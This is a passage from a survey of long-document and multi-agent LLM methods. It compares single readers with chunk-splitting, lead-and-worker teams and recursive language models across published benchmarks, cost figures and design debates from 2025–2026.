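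### Must splitting win on a long enough text?

Xu and colleagues prove that, under two premises, a system that splits the document beats even a stronger single reader beyond some length. First, the single reader's loss L must grow faster than linearly with document length T, so that L/T increases without limit. Second, the splitting system must use chunks of fixed size, with the loss and overhead per chunk below some constant. The splitting system's total loss then grows at most linearly with T, so the single reader's loss eventually exceeds it.

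The first premise can be checked against the paper's own accuracy figures, which the table converts into losses using natural logarithms. Key lookup means finding the value stored under a given key in a long list of random key-value pairs, and number finding means finding, for example, the fifth largest number in a list.

| Single reader and task | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
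|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, key lookup | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, number finding | 0.46 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o mini, key lookup | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini, number finding | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, key lookup | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, number finding | 0.65 | 0.94 | 2.41 |

If loss grew in proportion to length, it would double from each column to the next. For the two weaker models, it more than doubled in the last step. GPT-4o made no errors on key lookup at any length from 1,000 tokens up, and its loss on number finding grew by a factor of 1.8 in the last step. Its curve bends upwards, but within this range the premise does not hold for the strongest model tested. No finite range could establish the premise, because it concerns what happens as length increases forever. It must also fail on multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options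 scores about 0.25 and so limits the loss to about 1.4.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that, in experiments with five models and four tasks, longer inputs lowered performance even when the models could retrieve all the relevant evidence and the inputs contained no distractions. This supports a weaker version of the premise, because it shows that reading loss exists but not that it grows faster than length.

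The second premise is also doubtful for very long texts. Xu and colleagues assume that merging loss grows no faster than the number of chunks. But the manager has to read every report, and the reports' combined length grows with the text. If each 1,000-token chunk produces a 100-token report, a text of ten million tokens produces a million tokens of reports, and the manager has the same problem as a single model reading a long text. Merging in stages keeps each input short, but errors accumulated across the stages in the 2021 book summaries.

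Even when both premises hold, the proof guarantees only that splitting does better than reading the document whole, and fidelity can still be low. A loss of 0.01 per chunk adds up to 1 over 100 chunks, which means a fidelity of 0.37. Over 500 chunks, the fidelity is below 0.01.

The length at which splitting starts to do better also depends on the models used. Suppose the single reader's loss is aT² and the splitting system's is cT. The curves cross at T = c/a, so if a new model halves a and leaves c unchanged, the crossing length doubles. The new model may also do better as a worker, but it has less room to improve if workers already make few errors on short chunks. A fixed loss from splitting, which better reading doesn't remove, increases the crossing length further.

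Splitting a document can be cheaper than reading it whole at lengths where it doesn't yet improve accuracy. With standard attention, the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of its length. Cutting 128,000 tokens into chunks of 8,000 reduces that computation about sixteenfold, and a cheaper model can process the chunks in parallel.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested the trade-off on six tasks with 128,000-token inputs, using chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares single-pass results with results at the best chunk size for each task. The metric is a word-overlap score for open questions, ROUGE for summaries, and accuracy for the rest.

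| Task | GPT-4o mini, single pass | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, single pass | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lookup | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Number finding | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summaries | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Masked character | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

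Splitting helped on every task except the masked-character one. On number finding, Llama with splitting also scored well above GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 in a single pass. Choosing the best chunk size after seeing the scores makes splitting look better, though. On open questions, Llama scored 0.63 with 16,000-token chunks but only 0.44 with 1,000-token chunks, worse than reading the whole text. However, trying each size on only five documents was enough to identify the best one for Llama on this task.

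The summary result is weak evidence about coherence because ROUGE does not penalise incoherence, as Goyal and colleagues had found. A disconnected list of the right events could score well. Gupta and colleagues avoided ROUGE even for scoring answers to questions, because it penalises correct answers that are long or phrased differently from the reference. The same objection applies to the book summaries in the Chain of Agents experiments.

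In the masked-character task, the model receives dialogue scripts with one character's name hidden and must identify that character. The clues may be in how other people speak to the character in widely separated scenes. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.04 with 1,000-token chunks to 0.17 with 64,000-token chunks, as one would expect if smaller chunks separated more of the clues. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.12 to 0.16.

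*Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a plain-language account of this research by Together AI, which took part in it, concludes that a strong model reading everything is "still the only way to go" when a clue on page 1 connects to page 100. The table gives this limited support, since single-pass reading also failed more than 80% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues got a very different result on the InfiniteBench version of the task, where splitting doubled Qwen2-72B's score from 23.0 to 46.5. Two human experts judged those answers, and the systems and models differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The form of the reports may explain much of the difference. If one scene nearly gives the name away, a worker can return the name with a high confidence rating, and the final call can choose it over weak guesses from other parts of the text. That would make the task partly a search for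 the most revealing scene. It therefore isn't a clean example of a holistic task, and Xu and colleagues' result doesn't prove that every kind of splitting fails on the task.

Overlapping the chunks barely helped. With 1,000 tokens of overlap, Llama's masked-character score stayed at 0.07 for 16,000-token chunks and 0.05 for 4,000-token chunks. Its score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with the larger chunks. Overlap can preserve a sentence or conversation that would otherwise be split between chunks, but it can't connect scenes 50,000 tokens apart.

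Better instructions made more difference. The system's planning call, using Qwen2.5-72B, wrote separate prompts for the workers and the manager, and could revise them once after seeing mistakes on a few test cases. This clearly improved results on number finding and multiple-choice questions compared with giving every worker the original task. Xu and colleagues count the improvement as a reduction in merging loss, but by their own definitions some of it must be a reduction in splitting loss, because the new instructions also change what a perfect worker would return.

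The planner writes these instructions without having read the document, so they can be flawed. In one example, the question is how users plan to dress for a master's graduation, with four answer options. The planner's instructions limited each worker to details relevant to one option but didn't specify which one. A worker following these instructions could leave out the evidence for the right answer.

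### Stronger readers and longer texts

By 2026, some models could read a million tokens with far less loss, and Li and colleagues compared them with a system that splits the document into chunks, using texts of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. The system's lead agent never receives the document. It sends a question to one worker per chunk, collects the findings, and uses them to write the next question. For the film example, the first question can be who directed each film, and the second when those directors died. An ordinary map-reduce system has only one round, so its workers would have to pick out the death dates as relevant before the system had identified the directors.

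The table shows accuracy on 128 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The two single readers are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model with a million-token window, and the small Qwen3.5-4B. The splitting system uses Qwen3.5-4B for both the lead agent and the workers.

| Length in tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, single pass | Qwen3.5-4B, single pass | Qwen3.5-4B, split |
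|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 92.2% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| 56,000 | 90.6% | 83.6% | 87.8% |
| 112,000 | 92.2% | 82.8% | 87.5% |
| 224,000 | 87.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| 448,000 | 82.8% | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| 896,000 | 80.5% | 39.1% | 87.0% |

The small model did better by splitting a document than by reading it whole from about 56,000 tokens. The same splitting system overtook DeepSeek reading the whole document only somewhere between 224,000 and 448,000 tokens, so a better reader raised the length at which splitting wins several times over. Differences of a few points are uncertain with so few questions.

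On HotpotQA, DeepSeek's accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 78.9% between the shortest and longest texts, and the splitting system scored higher at every length. But the lead agent had trained on HotpotQA questions. A larger, 9-billion-parameter version without that training averaged 76.2%, below DeepSeek's 80.5%.

Li and colleagues also isolated the effect of chunking by keeping the lead agent but giving a single worker the whole document instead of small chunks. At 7,000 tokens, this lowered the HotpotQA score only slightly, from 85.7% to 83.9%. At 224,000 tokens, which still fitted in the worker's normal window, it lowered the score from 83.1% to 71.1%. Short inputs therefore helped this small model even when the lead agent asked good questions.

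Splitting has little to gain on short documents, because models lose little accuracy when reading them whole. *ChunkRank* (2026) compared the two methods using Claude Haiku 4.5. They scored about the same when one passage was enough to answer a question. On HotpotQA documents averaging 1,300 tokens, reading the whole document scored 55.1, while splitting it into chunks of at most 256 tokens scored 34.6. However, the splitting system took the first non-empty answer from any chunk, so it never combined evidence across chunks.

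Each of these questions has a short answer that depends on a few passages, so a lead agent can find the passages one at a time. Guo, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decomposition*, tested splitting and search methods on different kinds of material and found that the methods did worse on documents whose parts depend strongly on one another. They propose estimating this dependence for each document and choosing a method accordingly. That should help when the dependence is easy to detect, but an estimate could miss the links in the sisters' novel for the same reason a worker would.

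## 2025–2026: lead agents with workers against single agents

In 2025 several companies began to offer systems that split up tasks that come without a document to divide. These systems are made up of agents, language models that use tools such as web search or a code editor in a loop until they finish a task. Every page an agent opens and every command it runs adds text to its context window. Over a task that takes hours, this text can outgrow the window or become long enough to cause reading loss, even if the user's request was one sentence.

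One remedy is to have a lead agent plan the work, assign subtasks to workers and combine their results. Li and colleagues' lead agent did this for questions about a fixed document, with one worker per chunk. Searching the open web or writing a new program offers no ready-made chunks, so the lead agent also has to decide how to divide the work.

### Anthropic's research system

The best-known example is Claude's Research feature, which Anthropic described in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. The lead agent plans how to research the user's question and starts several workers, which Anthropic calls subagents. Each worker explores one aspect of the question in its own context window and condenses its findings for the lead. Anthropic calls this condensing the essence of search, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The lead therefore holds the question,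 the plan and the workers' reports, but not the pages the workers read. A further agent handles citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, equivalent to going from 40 to about 76 correct answers out of 100. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent searched sequentially and failed, while the team divided the search and succeeded. This task is about as easy to divide as counting words, because a worker can look up one company's board without knowing anything about another's.

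The team also used far more tokens. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, reports Anthropic's figures as about 4 times the tokens of an ordinary chat for a single agent and about 15 times for a multi-agent system, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic said that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% figure is therefore weak evidence that splitting itself helps. However, a single agent can't use four times as many tokens if its context window fills up first, so the team's extra windows may make the extra token use possible.

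ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that Anthropic's system of a lead agent with workers suits questions whose parts can be pursued in parallel and works less well for tightly interdependent tasks such as coding.

### Cognition's objection

In the same month Cognition, which makes the software-writing agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents". The post's main example is a clone of *Flappy Bird*, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, the lead agent assigns the background to one worker and the bird to another. The first worker misreads its subtask and builds something that looks like *Super Mario Bros.* The second makes a bird that doesn't match it, and the lead has to combine the two.

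An obvious fix is to tell both workers that the game is *Flappy Bird*. Cognition wanted to share the full record of what each agent had done as well, because a worker's instructions leave out much of what the lead has learned from files, questions and answers. But Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, argued in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) that even the full record is not enough if the workers run at the same time, because every action involves unstated decisions. One worker might draw in blocky pixels and the other in smooth cartoon shapes if nobody has chosen a style. In software, workers might choose conflicting programming interfaces or write the same code. Yan therefore preferred agents that work one after another, each with the record of what came before.

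This problem goes beyond the one with the book summaries. The joke, the birthday and the piano were in the novel before anyone cut it up, so a worker could at least have copied them out. But the art style of a new game doesn't exist until somebody chooses it, so a worker can't learn another's choice in advance, however carefully it reads.

The best argument for Anthropic's side is that a single agent that keeps a complete record will eventually run out of room in its context window. Yan accepted this and said that Cognition had trained a special model to compress an agent's history. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, pointed out that an agent with a separate compressing model is already a multi-agent system. Like updating a book summary, compression is also risky because the model has to decide what matters before the rest of the work is done.

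Cognition's best reply is that Anthropic's example involves only reading. A worker that looks up a company's board makes few decisions that other workers must match. Yan observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, at the time limited its workers to tasks such as searching files. He added that even read-only workers can return contradictory reports, which the lead must reconcile without having seen the evidence. According to Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, LangChain made the same distinction between the two posts, saying that reading is easier to run in parallel than writing.

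In spring 2026 Cognition partly revised its position, writing that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now worked, in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes at a time. One of its products is an agent that reviews code without seeing the history of the agent that wrote it. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports, from Cognition's own figures, that this agent catches an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe.

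### Equal budgets

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and noted that improvements over single agents were often minimal. Such comparisons are hard to interpret when the systems use different prompts, tools and amounts of computation.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools, the same task prompts and a matched budget averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

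The table shows how two of the teams performed relative to the single agent. One had a lead agent that directed the workers and checked their results. In the other, the workers did not communicate, and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them.

| Tasks | Success rate, single agent | Change with a lead and workers | Change with isolated workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
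| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The other two teams let workers exchange messages directly, which improved results on web research by up to 9.2%. The average change across all four teams and all six sets of tasks was −0.3%.

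The finance tasks split into separate streams. One worker could analyse news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, while the single agent went through the sources in turn and covered each only thinly. The crafting tasks had almost nothing to split. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, the single agent looked up the recipe and moved six blocks into the crafting grid. The team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning. Needless coordination therefore caused most of the large loss on these tasks, so the result is little evidence of how teams perform when they break up a problem that is both large and tightly connected.

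The web research result suggests that much of Anthropic's gain may have come from using more tokens, since the advantage on research almost vanished when the lead and its workers had no more tokens than a single agent. But a budget of 4,800 tokens is very little for research, and a team has to share it, so the study may understate what teams can do with the budgets they get in practice. Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford found in April 2026 that single agents also did better than teams with equal thinking tokens on questions that link several facts, as reported by Thrift (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

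Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that isolated workers amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for workers under a lead. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The overall failure rates were much closer, at 63.0% for isolated workers, 53.7% with a lead and 53.4% for a single agent. Checking by a lead did seem to prevent some mistakes. Failures to use something the agents had already established were at 8.3% with a lead, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for isolated workers. Cognition's argument implies that teams would have more of these failures than single agents, so this is some evidence that a lead can keep track of what its workers have found.

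The study's rule of thumb is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. It comes from only six sets of tasks, and the term for this effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for similarities within each set. A different term remained significant, but it shows only that teams score higher where single agents do too. The command-line tasks also don't fit the rule well, since the single agent was far below 45% and the team with a lead still did worse.

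### Hundreds of agents on one codebase

Cursor, another maker of coding tools, had many agents write to the same project at once, the case Cognition had warned about. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin reports that the company began with agents of equal status that claimed tasks in a shared file. Locks stopped two agents from taking the same task, but agents held the locks too long or failed to release them. Twenty agents completed about as much work as two or three would have. Removing the locks helped, but agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for getting a feature working from end to end.

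Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas, so the planning was recursive. Workers completed their tasks without coordinating with each other or considering the project as a whole. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Hundreds of workers ran this way for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

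The company had also built an integrator, an agent for quality control and for resolving conflicts between workers' changes. The company dropped the integrator because it "created more bottlenecks than it solved", and the workers could handle the conflicts themselves.

The shared codebase helped connect the workers' pieces, because each worker could read what the others had written. The merge steps in the book summaries could not consult the original text. The planners also kept reviewing the project as they created tasks, and code itself gives some feedback, because a program often fails to run when two parts conflict.

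Lin's report shows that the arrangement can produce a very large program, but it contains no comparison with a single agent, so whether it beats one agent with the same budget remains open. The program's quality is also uncertain. In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin calls the browser almost entirely runnable, but adds that Cursor never meant outsiders to use it and expected imperfections. Cursor attributes the benefit of a newer version of the system less to parallel work than to dividing the context, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. A single agent has to keep both the goal and the current detail in its context window, while a planner needs only the goal and a worker only the detail.

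### Building whole programs in autumn 2026

Lyu and colleagues compared a single agent working alone with a lead agent that was allowed to delegate the same tasks. Cursor's report lacks this comparison, though it covers larger programs. Lyu and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, on two benchmarks. NL2Repo provides a written specification for a Python library. ProgramBench provides a program's documentation and a working copy that the agent can run but whose code it can't read. In both, hidden tests measure how well the rebuilt version works. The lead agent typically started 7 to 10 workers per run.

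The results below come from 30 randomly drawn tasks per benchmark. The scores are the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Lead with workers | Cost relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
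| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains are small and noisy. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task. When Lyu and colleagues compared the arrangements at equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. A team with cheaper workers scored slightly below the single agent on both benchmarks.

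Teams had an early lead over single agents on NL2Repo but not on ProgramBench. After five minutes on NL2Repo, teams passed 47.2% of the tests and single agents 16.9%. These tests check each part of the library separately, so a part written by one worker can pass before the others exist. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the parts, and teams wrote that file later than single agents did.

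*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, reports a similar comparison on 50 complete web applications. Vals AI gave each lead up to five workers at a time and varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks.

| Model and effort | Score, single / team | Cost per application, single / team | Minutes, single / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
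| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only the 7.3-point gain for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Running that model as a single agent at higher effort raised the score more, by 11.4 points, although it cost more than the team and took three times as long. This again suggests that some of a team's gain comes from extra computation, which a single agent can also use. Opus had less room to improve because it already passed about nine in ten tests.

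Most of the extra cost came from rereading. Each worker has its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the system resends all of it to the model at every step. For Opus at maximum effort, the workers together read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

### More checking

Teams had a larger advantage over single agents on ProgramBench's hard tasks, and Lyu and colleagues studied 16 of these tasks to find out why. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent passed 56.4% of the tests and the team passed 8.8 percentage points more. Single agents mostly stopped too early. In all 17 single-agent runs that the researchers reviewed by hand, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. One agent had rebuilt a database tool without ever connecting it to a database.

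The researchers then told a single agent to try every command and option of the original program before writing any code, record the results, and check its own version against them before finishing. The instruction raised the score by 6.7 points, about three-quarters of the team's gain, and increased the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for the team. On atlas, a task to rebuild a database schema tool, the single agent scored 47% without the instruction and 75% with it, while the team scored 77%.

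On the median task, the instruction added only 1.3 points and the team 4.9, so a few large improvements account for much of the instruction's average gain. The instruction added less than a point on average with GPT-6 Sol and nothing with GPT-6.1 Sol. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which have no original program to compare with, telling the agent to check every example in the specification lowered the scores.

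The team's advantage over a single agent also shrank, from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On its own, GPT-6.1 Sol works much longer before stopping than the earlier models did, and it scored 88% on atlas. Part of the apparent benefit of workers was therefore that the team kept working after earlier single agents would have stopped.

More checks don't guarantee that the whole result gets checked. Factory, which sells coding agents, writes in *What it takes for coding agents to complete large software tasks* that an agent tests each piece in the setting that produced it, and that every judgement can be reasonable while parts of the overall result remain unmeasured. The 2021 book summariser's training had the same weakness, since labellers judged each call only against its own input.

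### Fresh context

A worker also starts with an empty history, which can be useful in itself, because once a false belief is in the context window, the model reads it again at every step. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) gives an example from Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on an early *Pokémon* game. A guard in the game wants lemonade, but in a later remake he wants tea. The model somehow came to believe it needed tea and spent many hours looking for it.

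To separate this effect from the others, Lyu and colleagues let single agents work on three hard programs for 8 to 12 hours, until their progress had slowed. They then continued from the same code, either by resuming the old session or by starting a new one every three hours with the agent's history cleared. The fresh sessions were ahead during the first hour in all six comparisons. They ended clearly higher in only one, where GPT-6.1 Sol was rebuilding delta, a tool that displays the differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests. The fresh agents read the notes and the manual, tried a range of options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

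A new team starting from the same code improved faster than the fresh single agents, but did no better at the same total cost. Most of the benefit of starting a team on existing code may therefore come from starting again. Starting again loses little in software, because the code preserves the work when the history is gone. It would be riskier for an agent halfway through interpreting a novel, because the agent's understanding may exist only in its history.

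### Division of labour

The evidence is weakest for the remaining benefit, that of splitting the task itself. In the long runs on delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team divided its program into 22 files. The team scored clearly higher at equal cost, and fresh sessions for the single agent didn't close the gap. The more modular code may be the reason, since an agent can change one file without considering everything else. Part of the gap came from the instructions, because the lead agent was told to split the work into modules. When a single agent received the same instructions, they accounted for at most a quarter of the gap after four hours. These results come from one program with one long run per arrangement, and nobody has directly tested whether the modular code caused the better score.

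The same study contains the clearest example of how dividing work can cause failures. For a version of the programming language Lua, the lead wrote the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a different worker. The libraries passed a few tests that the single agent's version failed. But two of them, for debugging and for pausing and resuming functions, need access to the core's record of which functions are currently running, and no agent provided that access. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent's program passed, 69 depended on it. Even if each worker had written its library well, the program would still have failed these tests. This is a variant of Cognition's objection, in which every agent left out a shared part instead of two workers making conflicting choices.

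A lead can also break a connection after the workers have finished. When a team rebuilt solar, a compiler for the Solidity language, the lead added an error check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, which appears in every line that imports another file. The lead then ran 27 tests, but all used one-line programs, so none revealed the fault. The team scored 20.4 points below the single agent, although most of the tests it failed were ones it had never passed, even before the lead added the check.

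One response to such failures is to decide how the parts will connect before building them. In the Vals AI tests, Claude Opus 5.5 usually began by writing a shared contract for how the parts of the application would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. GPT 6 Sol divided the application among parallel workers within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's method is close to what Yan recommended, but it is slow and produced no significant gain over a single Opus agent. The single agent was already so good at these applications that the result is weak evidence of how the method would do on harder ones.

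### Folding workers back into the main agent

By October 2026 Anthropic was advising many of its business customers to use fewer workers. *Building agents* (2026) recommends moving the work of planners, subject specialists and the agents that sort incoming requests back into the main agent. That agent can load instructions and tools for a subject only when it needs them, which keeps its context short without dividing the task. In comparisons at several companies, Anthropic found that this design frequently did better than teams of agents, often at lower cost and with less delay. The article gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

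Anthropic still uses workers in its own research system. It recommends them when a long context measurably harms performance, when several tasks can run in parallel and their context windows can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent struggles with conflicting instructions or too many tools. The designs it criticises usually followed a company's organisation chart, with one worker for each department or type of problem. One company had about a dozen specialist workers behind a single customer-facing service and struggled to make their answers sound consistent.

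## 2025–2026: models that write programs to call themselves on a text

A lead agent that delegates in words has to write out each subtask, and the workers' reports take up room in its context window. This is practical for ten workers but not for ten thousand. A program can start ten thousand calls with a short loop and keep the results in memory, outside any model's context window.

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025, revised May 2026), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab of MIT had models themselves write the programs that call them on a text. Their recursive language model (RLM) takes in a text and returns a text, as an ordinary model does, but no single call has to take in the whole input.

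### What the root model holds

An RLM works as follows:

1. The system stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python environment, which keeps its variables from one command to the next. It also provides a function that calls a language model on any piece of text.
2. A model called the root receives a description of the variable: its length, a short prefix, and how to access parts of it.
3. The root writes code. The code can print an extract, search for a word, or cut the text into slices and call a model on each slice in a loop. It stores the results in new variables.
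4. The environment runs the code. The system adds the code to the root's history, with only the beginning of whatever the code printed.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable for the final answer, which the system returns.

The root therefore holds a description of the text, its own code and some short printouts, and in the tests it also had the question. It can print short extracts of the text and of the calls' output, but it doesn't receive either in full. The printouts are kept short so that the root has to work through variables and calls instead of filling its own window. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds c, the root gets at most K/c turns. With a window of 272,000 tokens and, say, 2,000 tokens per turn, that is 136 turns, but each turn can start any number of calls.

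Recursion depth is the number of levels of model calls below the root. At depth zero, the root model can only run code. At depth one, it can also call ordinary models. At greater depths, it can also call other RLMs, each with its own environment and its own part of the text.

In the 2021 book summaries, a fixed program split the text, and results were always merged by summarizing them again. In the 2025–2026 systems, the root model chooses where to split the text, what instruction to give for each slice, and how to merge the results, which may take another model call or just code that adds up numbers. The original text stays available throughout, so the root model can have a later call reread it.

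One test question asked who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The prompt contained 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5, as the root, guessed from general knowledge which stew it might be. It searched for that name along with words from the question and found a promising article. A call on the article returned a name, Maria Dalmacio, and two more calls confirmed it. The run cost about eight cents. The root read a few snippets, which was enough because the answer was all in one place.

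### Labels for every line

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark where the answer can depend on nearly every line. Its synthetic half, OOLONG-synth, consists of long lists of short items, each with a date and a user number. In the part that Zhang and colleagues used, every item is a general-knowledge question whose answer belongs to one of six categories, such as place, person or number. A typical task is to say whether questions about numbers are more common than questions about abstract concepts. The list doesn't give the categories, so the model has to label every line and then count.

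A list of 131,000 tokens has about 3,200 lines, and a list twice as long needs twice as many labels. If the right answer is a number y and the model answers ŷ, it scores 0.75 to the power |y − ŷ|, so an answer off by one gets 0.75 and one off by five gets 0.24.

In OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues made from the same lists, a model must find every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having at least one question about a place or an abbreviation. Because n users form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the number of pairs grows quadratically, from 8,515 for 131 users to 34,191 for 262.

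The task is easier to split than that suggests, because in all 20 questions a program can check the condition for each user separately once it has the labels. In one run, Qwen3-Coder, a large Alibaba model, used language-model calls to label 787 lines in batches of 100. Ordinary code then picked out the 131 users who met the condition and paired them up. The language model's work grew only linearly, and no call had to judge how two entries were related. The sisters' novel does require such judgement, because the right label for the forgotten birthday depends on the other scenes.

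OOLONG-synth is close to an ideal case for an RLM. One correct label per line preserves everything the question needs, so there is no splitting loss, and code can count the labels without merging loss. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledged that a system could label the items one by one and add up the results. When they gave single readers the correct labels, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Single readers therefore struggled mostly to find the relevant lines and count them, which a program does reliably.

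### How much comes from the recursion

The table shows results with GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. The code questions are multiple-choice questions about software repositories, and the research questions are like the one about the stew. The coding agent is OpenCode, which can run commands but was not designed as an RLM.

| Method | Code questions | Research questions | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
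|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5, single pass | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, text in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| Coding agent, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, code only (depth 0) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
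| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the code and research questions, nearly all the gain came from keeping the text outside the context window. Many of these inputs didn't fit in GPT-5's context window. Moving the text into a file raised the coding agent's score on research questions from zero to 94.0, higher than any RLM's.

Recursion helped more on OOLONG. Without model calls, the RLM scored 8 points lower than GPT-5 reading the whole list, because code can search for keywords but can't classify questions by the type of answer they require. Adding one level of model calls raised the RLM's score by 20 points to 56.0, 12 points above GPT-5's. Each score is uncertain by about 7 points either way because the test had only 50 tasks.

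On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone accounted for more than half of the best score. GPT-5 may have scored only 0.1 in a single pass partly because writing out thousands of pairs takes tens of thousands of tokens, while a loop produces them at once. It isn't obvious why deeper recursion helped, because one level of calls is enough to label the lines. Perhaps calls with their own environments labelled them more accurately. With Qwen3-Coder, deeper recursion didn't help on this task, and on OOLONG it lowered the score from 48.0 at depth one to 26.0 at depth two. That model often wrote code with syntax errors, and at greater depths the calls made them too.

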